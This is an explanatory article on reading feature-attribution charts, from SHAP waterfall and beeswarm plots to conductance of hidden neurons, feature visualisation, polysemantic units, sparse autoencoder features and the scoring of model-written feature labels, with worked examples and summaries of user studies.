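A waterfall plot shows the addition by starting each bar where the previous one ended. According to SHAP's documentation page *waterfall plot*, the chart starts at the bottom with the base value. It then adds the contributions in order of size, smallest first, so hours move the total from −1.0 to −0.6, age moves it to −1.3, and education moves it to 0.2. Because the bars no longer share a starting line, their lengths are harder to compare. The chart also looks like a sequence of events, although the order depends only on the size of the contributions.

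A force plot puts all the contributions on a single strip, with red segments for positive ones to the left of the prediction and blue segments for negative ones to the right. Here red runs from −1.7 to 0.2 and blue from 0.2 to 0.9, and the base value of −1.0 falls inside the red. By default, SHAP leaves out the name of any feature that accounts for less than 5% of the total magnitude. The total here is 2.6, so a feature that contributed 0.1 would not be labelled.

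All three charts explain one output. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) notes that a waterfall chart cannot show a model with several classes, because each feature then has one SHAP value per class. An analyst can draw one waterfall for each class, or explain the difference between two classes' scores.

A chart of one prediction does not show what would happen if a feature changed. In an example from SHAP, a capital gain of $2,174 greatly lowers one person's predicted chance of a high income. A scatter plot of many people shows only that small gains lower the prediction compared with no gain, not that larger gains would lower it further.

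### Why a bar in log-odds is not a fixed step in probability

For many classifiers SHAP's bars are in log-odds, while most readers think in probabilities. The conversion from log-odds $z$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The example then becomes:

| Step | Log-odds | Probability | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | −1.0 | 26.9% | |
| Hours, +0.4 | −0.6 | 35.4% | +8.5 |
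| Age, −0.7 | −1.3 | 21.4% | −14.0 |
| Education, +1.5 | 0.2 | 55.0% | +33.6 |

The probability rises from 27% to 55%. The last column depends on the order in which the features are added. If education comes first, it adds 35.4 points instead of 33.6. For someone whose log-odds are already 4.0, the same +1.5 raises the probability only from 98.2% to 99.6%. But a bar in log-odds has a fixed effect on the odds, $p/(1-p)$, since adding 1.5 always multiplies them by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5.

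A caption is wrong if it calls the converted base value "the average probability", because the base value is an average of log-odds. If a model gives two people log-odds of −4 and 2, the average is −1, which converts to a probability of 27%. But their probabilities are 2% and 88%, which average 45%.

SHAP's force plot can label its axis with probabilities, but the segments stay in log-odds, so the distance from 90% to 99% is wider than the distance from 50% to 90%. A contributor to a GitHub discussion of the library suggests converting the base value and then rescaling all the contributions so that they sum to the new prediction. This gives education +35.1 points, age −16.4 and hours +9.4. The total is right and the contributions keep their proportions, but the individual figures are approximations. Another way to get bars in percentage points is to compute the SHAP values for the probability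 directly. With either method, the axis label should include the unit.

### What summaries over many cases hide

Developers also want to know which features matter across a whole dataset. SHAP's usual summary ranks features by their mean absolute SHAP value.

Averaging signed values instead can hide a feature entirely. If a feature contributes +2 in half the cases and −2 in the rest, its mean is 0, so a chart of signed means shows no bar for it. Its mean magnitude is 2, which gives it a long bar in a chart of mean magnitudes, but that chart doesn't show that the feature raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others.

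A Captum tutorial uses signed means for a small network that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The mean integrated gradients attribution for the number of siblings and spouses aboard is −0.119, but a histogram shows that almost no passengers have an attribution close to that mean. Most have an attribution of zero because they travelled without siblings or a spouse, which matches the baseline of zero, while a few have extremely negative values.

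The baseline also helps explain why age has the longest bar in that chart, at −0.454. The tutorial compares every passenger with someone aged zero, so nearly everyone is decades away from the baseline. If the baseline were the average age, the attributions for older and younger passengers could have opposite signs, and the bar might shrink.

Mean magnitudes can hide rare but strong effects. Suppose one feature contributes +4 in one case out of 100 and nothing otherwise, while another always contributes 0.1. Their mean magnitudes are 0.04 and 0.1, so the first ranks lower even though it can decide a case on its own. This happens in the real income dataset that SHAP uses as its example, where age has the largest mean magnitude but the largest effect on any one person comes from capital gain.

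Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, found that all ten developers they interviewed used the ranking by mean magnitude somewhere in their work. Some already knew that it misses rare, influential features. In a second study, seven developers saw rankings by four different statistics, including the range (the largest attribution minus the smallest). They found uses for the different rankings, but became less certain that they understood the model and worried about the extra time. Being less certain may be an improvement, since one ranking gives little reason for confidence about individual cases.

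Okeson and colleagues also warn that an average can hide how a model treats one group of people. Drawing separate bars for each group helps, and SHAP's *bar plot* does this for men and women. A feature that matters only for women then has a long bar for women and a short one for men, instead of a single medium-length bar.

A beeswarm plot shows every case. Each feature has a row, and each case is a dot in that row, placed at its SHAP value. Dots pile up where many cases have similar SHAP values. The feature that contributes +2 or −2 would appear as two separate clumps. Colour shows the feature's own value, so in SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, blue dots on the left of the age row mean that being young lowers the predicted chance of a high income.

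These colours are easy to misread. The waterfall and force plots use red and blue for positive and negative contributions, whereas the beeswarm uses them for high and low feature values. In the beeswarm, a blue dot on the right is a low value that raised the output. *InstaSHAP* (2025) criticises this double use and suggests removing the colour if readers won't look at separate plots of each feature's value against its contribution. Without colour, however, the beeswarm would no longer show that young people get lower predictions. SHAP lets users choose another colour scale, and a sequential one such as viridis avoids the confusion while keeping that information.

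### The remainder and correlated features

Charts usually show only the top ten features. Suppose a model has 100 features, of which ten have a mean magnitude of 0.3 and ninety have 0.05. The top ten add up to 3.0 and the rest to 4.5, so a chart of only the top ten omits 60% of the total. The chart should combine the remaining features into one bar, labelled with the number of features in it.

SHAP's waterfall chart combines the smallest contributions into one row. This row must show their signed sum for the chart to end at the prediction. Forty features at +0.1 and forty at −0.1 would therefore appear as zero, although their magnitudes total 8. Printing the total magnitude beside the bar would let readers see this cancellation.

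Correlated features cause a different problem, because a model can divide its reliance between them in many ways. Suppose a table has two identical education columns, both with a value of 1 for some person. A linear model of income could give them coefficients of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 3 and −1. With a baseline of zero, the attributions equal the coefficients. All three models make the same predictions, but the first makes one education column look important, the second makes both look moderately important, and the third makes education look like evidence both for and against a high income.

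SHAP can group redundant features in its bar chart. To measure redundancy, it trains small models that predict the outcome from pairs of features. In the income data, only relationship and marital status are more than 50% redundant, so the chart joins their bars with a bracket but keeps the bars separate. To show their joint contribution, the chart's maker should add the two SHAP values in each case before taking magnitudes, because adding the mean magnitudes would count +3 and −1 as 4 rather than 2.

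### How data scientists read these charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied whether such charts help the people who build models. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then planted these problems in an income dataset and a model trained on it. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions spike at that age.

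Eleven data scientists explored the model. Five used SHAP and six used InterpretML, a library that builds models by summing one curve per feature and draws similar charts. Any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem, yet participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Four noticed the spike at 38, and three noticed that education appeared in two columns. One participant wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another asked whether reading a force plot required calipers. Many also didn't notice that the charts had different axis ranges, so they misjudged the features' contributions.

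A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience asked what the axes meant. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis in charts of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for the ranked chart of the whole dataset. About half did not understand the axes at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. The percentages combine results for both libraries, so they do not measure SHAP alone. The marking was also strict, since repeating the axis title counted as only superficially accurate.

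Some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared the most important. They had less confidence in the model, but were no more likely to voice suspicion and rated it just as ready for deployment. Across all conditions, about two-thirds of participants gave it a high rating for deployment.

Unlike that study, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) included a group that worked without charts. In its experiment, 119 practitioners answered questions about a dataset of Titanic passengers and a model trained on it. Those who had static charts, from SHAP or a similar tool, spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without charts, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem. The researchers suggest that people stop at the first plausible answer. If so, clearer axis labels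 would fix only part of the problem, because the charts also gave people a reason to stop investigating.

People seem to do better when they only have to say which features mattered and in which direction. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested this with a five-feature loan model in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*. They showed each of 438 people, mostly non-experts, one of six displays of the same seven decisions. They asked what the outcome was, which feature was strongest and which features pushed towards each possible outcome.

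| Display | Mean comprehension score |
|---|---|
| LIME bars | 41.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 |
| ELI5 table of contributions | 36.3 |
| Curves of output against each feature | 23.9 |
| Rules | 23.0 |

LIME estimates contributions by fitting a simple linear model around one case. But every display of contributions in this study used the same numbers, so the differences come from the design. The LIME display also included a bar for the predicted probability and a table of values, which may explain its small lead. In a follow-up experiment, adding explicit outputs and contributions to the curves improved comprehension (effect size 0.68, usually considered medium).

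The curves and rules were at a disadvantage because they are not meant to rank features. But the bar charts' scores are consistent with the 2020 survey. A reader can see that education has the longest red bar without knowing that its length is measured in log-odds. Some participants found red for positive contributions counterintuitive, and few found the base value helpful. Labelling the start of a waterfall "average prediction" and its colours "raises" and "lowers" would address both complaints.

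*The explanation dialogues* (2025) also reported complaints from experts it consulted about explanations under the European Union's data protection law. Participants called a SHAP plot "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and one preferred written text. One participant thought customers could use such a plot to contest a decision even without understanding it.

### The same chart for a hidden layer

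Captum's Titanic tutorial draws a second chart, for the 12 neurons in the network's first hidden layer. It uses layer conductance, an extension of integrated gradients to hidden units. For a neuron with activation $y$, the conductance is

$$\int \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\, dy,$$

taken along the path from the baseline input to the actual one. It adds up how much each small change in the neuron changed the output, here the probability of survival. The same plotting function then draws the bars, but the labels are numbers instead of names. These are the four longest, averaged over the test passengers:

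| Neuron | Average conductance |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.295 |
| 5 | −0.134 |
| 8 | −0.121 |
| 0 | −0.115 |

The chart correctly ranks the neurons by their average effect, apart from numerical error. Conductance satisfies completeness, so the values for the 12 neurons should have the same total as those for the 12 input features, but the values printed in the tutorial sum to −0.66 for the neurons and −0.73 for the inputs. This numerical error probably comes from using too few integration steps.

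But the label "neuron 10" doesn't describe anything about passengers. Swapping neurons 10 and 3, along with all their connections, would leave the network's function unchanged but move the longest bar to another label. Retraining the network from a different random start could also give neuron 10 another role. Neighbouring bars have no more in common than distant ones.

Even the sign is hard to interpret without knowing what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0.2 at the baseline to 0.9, and each unit of activation lowers the output by 0.3. Its conductance is −0.21. A neuron whose activation falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and which raises the output by 0.3 per unit, has the same conductance. A negative value can therefore mean either that the neuron has detected something that counts against survival or that it has stopped detecting something that counts in favour of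 it. The tutorial says neurons 0 and 10 learn features negatively correlated with survival, but the bars alone are consistent with either explanation.

The tutorial therefore divides the conductance of these two neurons among the inputs. Neuron 0 depends mostly on age (−0.128). For neuron 10, the largest contributions come from being male (−0.210) and travelling third class (−0.116). A reader can connect the neurons to facts about passengers because there are only 12 inputs and each has a name. In an image network, the same step would produce a map of pixel attributions for each neuron, and the reader would still have to interpret each map.

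Bar charts also become too wide for large layers. At five pixels per bar, a layer of 4,096 neurons needs a chart more than ten times as wide as a 1,920-pixel screen. Showing only the top ten neurons makes the chart fit, but a label such as "neuron 417" still doesn't explain what the neuron represents, and the other 4,086 neurons may hold most of the attribution.

Unlabelled importance scores are enough for changing a network, but not for understanding it. Captum's *DLRM Tutorial*, about a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, discusses using neuron importance for pruning, which means removing parts of a network that contribute little. An engineer pruning a layer needs to know which neurons to remove and can then measure the loss in accuracy. Explaining why the model expects a click requires labels that describe what the neurons respond to.

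## Dividing a hidden layer into units a reader can understand

Units in a hidden layer have no familiar meaning, unlike the layout of a photograph or the column names of a table, and most layers have far too many units for anyone to check them all. No single layout suits every layer. Attributions for a convolutional layer can form a map because the layer has positions, but the 768 numbers that the language model BERT produces for a token have no meaningful order.

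GoogLeNet is an older image classifier that many studies of hidden layers still use. One of its middle layers, mixed4d, has 528 channels at every position of a 14 by 14 grid. That makes 103,488 neurons, far too many to show in a bar chart.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a hidden layer as a three-dimensional block of activations, with two dimensions for position in the image and one for the channel. Visualising the layer's attributions requires computing them, dividing the block into few enough pieces to display, and giving each piece a meaning.

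### Computing the attribution of a hidden unit

Olah and colleagues use activation times gradient, the hidden-layer version of gradient times input:

$$R_y = y \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}.$$

If a neuron has an activation of 4 and each extra unit of activation raises the class score by 0.5, its attribution is 4 × 0.5 = +2. This assumes that the slope stays at 0.5 down to an activation of zero, which is often false. For example, if a neuron's activation $y$ affects the output only through $\max(y - 1, 0)$, then at $y = 1.1$ the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so the neuron's attribution is 1.1, eleven times the output.

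Conductance avoids this error by following the unit along the path from the baseline to the input. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, derive it from integrated gradients. They split each input's gradient into the part that passes through each neuron, and then add up the parts for one neuron:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

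As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the neuron's value changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial y / \partial x_i$. The formula therefore reduces to the integral of $\partial F/\partial y$ over the changes in $y$, the form used earlier for the Titanic network. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derives an equivalence of this kind. This form takes much less computation because it needs only the neuron's value and $\partial F/\partial y$ at each step, not the neuron's gradient with respect to every pixel. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses it on a model for document search.

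In the example above, the output stays at zero while $y$ rises from 0 to 1, then climbs to 0.1, so the conductance is 0.1. Like integrated gradients, conductance credits a unit whose effect has levelled off, whereas activation times gradient gives it zero.

Dhamdhere and colleagues checked these numbers on GoogLeNet using 100 photographs. For each photograph, they switched off the ten channels with the highest conductance, one at a time, and recorded the drop in the logit of the predicted class. The drops had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, 0.92 with activation times gradient and 0.07 with the activation itself. The researchers discount the 0.92 because switching off one channel is much like taking a large gradient step. But someone who wants to predict the effect of removing a channel has good reason to prefer activation times gradient.

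Conductance did better at finding channels that matter for a whole class. In a second test, each method chose a few channels, and a simple classifier used only those channels to distinguish five classes. Averaged over four sets of classes, five channels chosen by conductance gave 69% accuracy, against 57% for activation times gradient and 47% for activation. With 20 channels, conductance and activation times gradient were close, at 88% and 84%.

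### Cutting the block by position, channel or neuron

A figure can sum the attributions across channels at each position, sum them across positions for each channel, or show every neuron separately.

| Cut | Pieces in mixed4d | What readers learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 196 | Where the evidence is | Which detectors supplied it |
| Channel | 528 | Which detectors mattered | Where they mattered |
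| Neuron | 103,488 | Both | The overall pattern, among so many numbers |

Dividing a hidden layer by position gives a coarse saliency map, much like Grad-CAM's. Olah and colleagues add what the network detected at each position, so a reader can ask whether the floppy ear at one spot favoured "Labrador retriever", as well as whether that spot mattered. They draw cells larger where the activations are stronger. When the user hovers over a cell, a legend lists the classes that cell supports most.

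GoogLeNet uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and puts checkerboard patterns into the gradients used for these maps. To remove them, Olah and colleagues changed how gradients pass through the pooling step and cancelled the remaining pattern. Anyone who does the same should say so in the caption, because the map no longer shows plain activation times gradient.

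Cutting by channel produces a ranked list of detectors, and hovering over one shows where it was active. But adding up positions can make an important channel vanish, as in this layer with two positions and two channels:

| | Ear channel | Fur channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Cushion | −3 | +2 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | +1 | +1 |

The ear channel has the largest attributions in the layer, but its total is 0 because it raised the score at the dog's head and lowered it by the same amount at the cushion. A list ranked by total would leave it out. The position totals have the same weakness. They are +2 for the head and −1 for the cushion, although the attributions at the cushion are larger in magnitude. As with the combined row of a waterfall chart, printing the total magnitude as well fixes this. Here it is 6 for the ear channel and 3 for the fur channel.

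### Grouping neurons by matrix factorisation

Many neurons are active together, and others barely respond to a given image. Olah and colleagues therefore look for groups that combine channels and positions. Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, works as follows for mixed4d:

1. Flatten the block into a matrix $A$ with one row for each of the 196 positions and one column for each of the 528 channels. A ReLU has just set any negative activations to zero, so no entry is negative.
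2. Choose a number of groups, for example six.
3. Fill two smaller matrices with non-negative starting values. $W$ has 196 rows and six columns, and $H$ has six rows and 528 columns.
4. Adjust $W$ and $H$ in turn to reduce the squared difference between $WH$ and $A$, keeping every entry at zero or above, until the fit stops improving.

Each group then has a row of $H$, which gives the weight of each channel in the group, and a column of $W$, which gives the group's strength at each position and can be drawn as a heatmap. Describing the six groups takes 4,344 numbers instead of 103,488.

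A layer with three positions and three channels shows how this works:

| | Ear | Snout | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of head | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Right of head | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ground | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce this table exactly. One has the recipe "2 ear, 1 snout" and strengths of 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions. The other has the recipe "1 grass" and strengths of 0, 0 and 3. A reader sees a dog's head and some ground instead of nine numbers. Allowing negative entries could make the method fit real layers more closely, but the groups would partly cancel each other. Olah and colleagues find non-negative groups more independent and meaningful, though they report this from experience and give no measurements.

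When attribution is computed as activation times gradient, a group's attribution is the sum of its parts' attributions. If the gradients are +0.5 for ear, −0.2 for snout and +0.1 for grass at every position, the head group gets +3.0 from the ear and −0.6 from the snout, for a total of +2.4, and the ground group gets +0.3. The figure no longer shows that the snout counted against the class. The factorisation grouped the snout with the ear because they were active together, regardless of how each affected the output. Olah and colleagues suggest factorising the gradients or the attributions instead if the figure is meant to explain those. Both can be negative, so the method would first have to separate positive and negative values or allow negative entries.

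The groups apply only to the image they were computed from, because $A$ contains only that image's activations. In a photograph of a cat, the ear channel might be active without the snout channel, so the recipe "2 ear, 1 snout" would fit badly. "Group 1" in one figure is therefore unrelated to "group 1" in the next, even if both are blue. To compare images, a designer can stack their rows into one tall matrix and factorise it once, which gives all the images the same recipes but usually describes each one less closely. In either case, the caption should give the number of groups and how much of the layer they leave unexplained.

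### Giving a unit a picture

However the layer is divided, each unit still needs a label the reader can understand. Olah and colleagues build a "semantic dictionary", which pairs each activation with a picture of what the neuron detects and sorts the pairs by the size of the activation. For an image of a Labrador, the list contains pictures of floppy ears, snouts and fur instead of index numbers. They prefer pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that respond to different degrees of droopiness and length.

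They make the pictures by feature visualisation. The procedure starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the unit's activation, changes the pixels to increase it, and repeats. In symbols, it looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big],$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation and $R(x)$ is a penalty on noisy images. Without a penalty or some similar constraint, the result usually looks like static. The constraints make the pictures readable, but they also make it hard to tell which parts come from the unit and which from the designer's taste.

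The simplest alternative is to show the photographs from a dataset that activate the unit most. Supporters of synthetic images object that some features usually occur together in photographs. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so nine photographs of dogs cannot show whether a unit detects the eye or the face. A synthetic image should contain only what activates the unit.

### Do the pictures help people?

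In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw reference images for a channel of GoogLeNet and chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people found the same advantage for photographs and no significant difference between experts and laypeople. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for a synthetic image and 73% for a photograph, so much of the benefit is lost when a figure shows one picture per unit.

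This task favours photographs in one respect, because the new images were photographs too. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim that synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more. They were right about 67% of the time with synthetic reference images, 66% to 67% with photographs or mixtures, and 60% with no references. Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs did, even though this task should have suited them best.

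Both studies chose photographs that activate a unit very strongly, and Borowski and colleagues set them against photographs that activate it least. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the first kind of task on 767 units from nine image networks, with more than 1,900 participants (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*). With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network. When the researchers took the test images from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell close to chance. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than GoogLeNet. A row of top examples therefore shows little about a unit's ordinary behaviour, and a figure can cover more of that behaviour by adding examples with medium and weak activations.

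### When a feature visualisation misleads

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a developer can make feature visualisations display almost anything. Suppose a unit $F$ detects feathers and a unit $D$ detects doughnuts. They add a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and build a new unit

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)),$$

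where $k$ is a large constant. On a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During feature visualisation, the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$, so the picture shows a doughnut although the unit detects feathers in every photograph. Doing this for the whole last layer of GoogLeNet lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second trick gave all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical pictures without changing its accuracy at all.

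Such tampering mostly concerns auditors who receive a model from someone with something to hide. But Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They made synthetic images for its output classes and compared their activations with those of photographs. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat resembled those for the synthetic cat about as little as they resembled those for photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. The synthetic images reached the right output largely through different activations, so they are weak evidence of how the network processes photographs.

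Feature visualisations also have a mathematical limit, because they show roughly where a function is highest, and many functions share the same highest point. Both $x$ and $x^{10}$ rise from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, but at $x = 0.8$ the first is 0.8 and the second is 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the highest and lowest points does not guarantee that a reader can tell even whether a new input produces a value nearer the maximum or the minimum. Feature visualisations can still help without such a guarantee, and Borowski's participants did far better than chance with synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form ideas about a unit, not to confirm those ideas.

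Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) try to make the pictures more natural in *VITAL*. Their method adjusts an image until its activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real images that excite the unit, rather than pushing an activation as high as possible. This discourages repeated eyes or feathers. For units inside the network, it also gives more weight to activations that contributed to the unit.

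In a user study, 58 participants rated how well pictures matched a class name or a set of real image patches, and described other pictures in their own words. VITAL did better than the competing methods on all three tasks. The median similarity between the free descriptions and the correct class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL, on a measure where identical meanings score 1.

These tasks measure whether people recognise what a picture shows, whereas the earlier studies measured whether people could use it to predict the unit's activation. VITAL also copies statistics from real images, so its pictures might resemble the patches that participants compared them with. The study did not test whether VITAL's pictures are more informative than real images, so photographs remain the safer default, with synthetic images as a supplement.

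### Units with several meanings

Better pictures will not help if a unit has no single meaning. Olah and colleagues found "poly-semantic" neurons in GoogLeNet that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. If cats activate such a neuron slightly more than cars do, the nine photographs that activate it most may all show cats, and a figure would label it "cat" even when a car activated it.

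One explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, so it gives each feature a direction, meaning a pattern of activations across several neurons, instead of a neuron of its own. Two neurons can hold three features in this way:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Neuron 1 responds to cats and cars, and neuron 2 to boats and cars. Neither stands for a single object, but together they distinguish all three. However, a faint cat beside a faint boat, each at strength 0.7, produces the same activations as a car. If cats and boats seldom appear together, this ambiguity rarely arises. Zimmermann and his co-authors had thought that larger networks might need less superposition and so have clearer units, but they found no such improvement.

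Top examples can also suggest a single meaning where there is none. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) listed the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have given the neuron a clear but incomplete label.

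Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and in 14% of the random sets. But both also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, which is a mixture of neurons with arbitrary weights. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore not evidence that a particular neuron represents a concept. Each neuron also showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four text collections.

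Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that the illusion arises because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours, so they have something in common, but a different dataset has different sentences at its edge. Makers of figures can guard against the illusion by showing top examples from several datasets and naming the datasets in the caption.

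### Learned features and their pages

If a network stores concepts as directions, a figure could show those directions instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to find them. It rewrites a layer's activations $a$ as a sum of learned directions $d_j$, each with a non-negative strength $f_j$:

$$a \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j.$$

In a common version, training reduces the error plus a penalty on the total strength, so that only a few of many thousands of learned features are active at once:

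$$\Big\| a - \sum_j f_j d_j \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j.$$

In the two-neuron example, activations of (0.7, 0.7) can be read as "cat" and "boat" at 0.7 each, a total strength of 1.4, or as "car" alone at a strength of 1, so the penalty favours "car".

A learned feature can have an attribution, just as a neuron can. For a feature, activation times gradient is the feature's strength multiplied by the rate at which the output changes along the feature's direction. The part of $a$ that the autoencoder fails to rebuild also has an attribution, and a chart that omits it may leave out much of the evidence.

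Learned features still need labels, because training gives each one only a number. Neuronpedia, a public website, has pages for individual features that show text excerpts that activate the feature, how strongly each token activates it, and a short description written by a language model. Such a page is a semantic dictionary entry for text, and it has the same weaknesses as top examples. The features are also not fixed facts about the model. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learn different features.

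### Scoring labels written by a model

Nobody can check thousands of labels by hand, so researchers have a second language model test them. It reads a label and has to predict when the feature is active. Four scores are in use:

| Score | What the second model judges |
|---|---|
| Simulation | How active the feature is on each token |
| Detection | Whether an excerpt activates the feature |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit the label |
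| Purity | Whether excerpts match the label, to see if the strongest activations belong only to that concept |

A label's score depends heavily on the choice of test excerpts. If the inactive excerpts are random, a vague label such as "medical text" can score well for a feature that responds only to drug names. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a harder test by including inactive excerpts on which a similar feature is active. It also includes weakly activating excerpts, not only the strongest ones, and has two language models write labels and test each other's.

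Van der Ben and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on such choices by changing one part of the procedure at a time. In each experiment, they scored about 250 features from autoencoders for two language models. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores due to lasting differences between features, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor. When they changed only the random sample of activating excerpts, drawing a new one from the same texts, reliability was 0.35 at best and below zero for simulation. For most of the scores, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance.

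Averages hide how much the scores of individual features vary between text samples. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score for one model stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 while individual features moved up and down the ranking. Printing one score beside a label therefore gives readers a false sense of precision. Printing scores from several samples would show them how far to trust any one score.

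A high score may not require reading the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features on Neuronpedia. The active excerpts were 17 tokens long and cut around the strongest activation, so the ninth token was nearly always marked. The ninth token was almost never marked in the inactive excerpts. A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over active and inactive excerpts, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

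Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code. If the marks in inactive excerpts were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880 and would no longer do significantly better than the language models. But another rule, which only counts the marks, scored 0.969 and does not depend on the reconstructed positions. The result shows that the test has a shortcut, but not that the language models used it. In the few cases where the ninth token pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely chose that answer.

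Labels do carry some information. On excerpts cut at random places, one model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it read the right labels and at 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. The comparison with shuffled labels is more informative than the score alone, and a feature page could easily show both. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) instead leaves out labels and uses intruder detection, in which a judge looks for the excerpt that does not belong with the others. This tests whether a feature's examples have something in common, though Bolukbasi's random directions show that a feature may pass this test without being meaningful.

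### Responding to something is not the same as contributing

Pictures, examples and labels describe what a unit responds to in general. An attribution describes how much it contributed to one output on one input. Figures often combine the two in a single row of labelled icons, and readers may take the first icon for the main reason for the prediction. Consider three channels in a classifier that has labelled a photograph "Labrador":

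| Channel's label | Activation | Gradient for "Labrador" | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Floppy ear | 4 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Cat's face | 3 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

A semantic dictionary sorted by activation puts grass first, although the grass had no effect on the score by this measure. It puts the cat's face just below the floppy ear, although the two had opposite effects. Sorting by attribution puts the ear first and removes the grass. Both lists are correct, but only the one sorted by attribution explains the prediction. The correlation of 0.07 between activations and the effect of switching channels off suggests that the two orders will often differ in real networks.

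Görgün and colleagues give a real example, a neuron that detects an ear. One channel in an earlier layer responded strongly to the ear and another to the background, but only the first was relevant to the neuron. A picture based on activations alone would have included the background too, because the ear and the background often occur together.

Even a correct attribution can have the wrong label. If the neuron that responds to cats and cars has an attribution of +2 for a photograph of a street, an icon of a cat will lead readers to believe that the model detected a cat. Showing the part of the photograph where the neuron was most active would let them see the car. For text, the figure can show the unit's general label alongside the current input, with the tokens that activated the unit highlighted.

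Examples can also be chosen by contribution instead of activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues found three channels in a review classifier that had high conductance for "not good" in the sentence "this is not good". They then searched about 4,000 other sentences for those where the same channels had high conductance. Many of the sentences they found contained negations or other words that weaken a statement, but a few did not. These examples show where a unit affects the output, which is closer to what the reader of an attribution figure needs, though they depend on the chosen output and the baseline.

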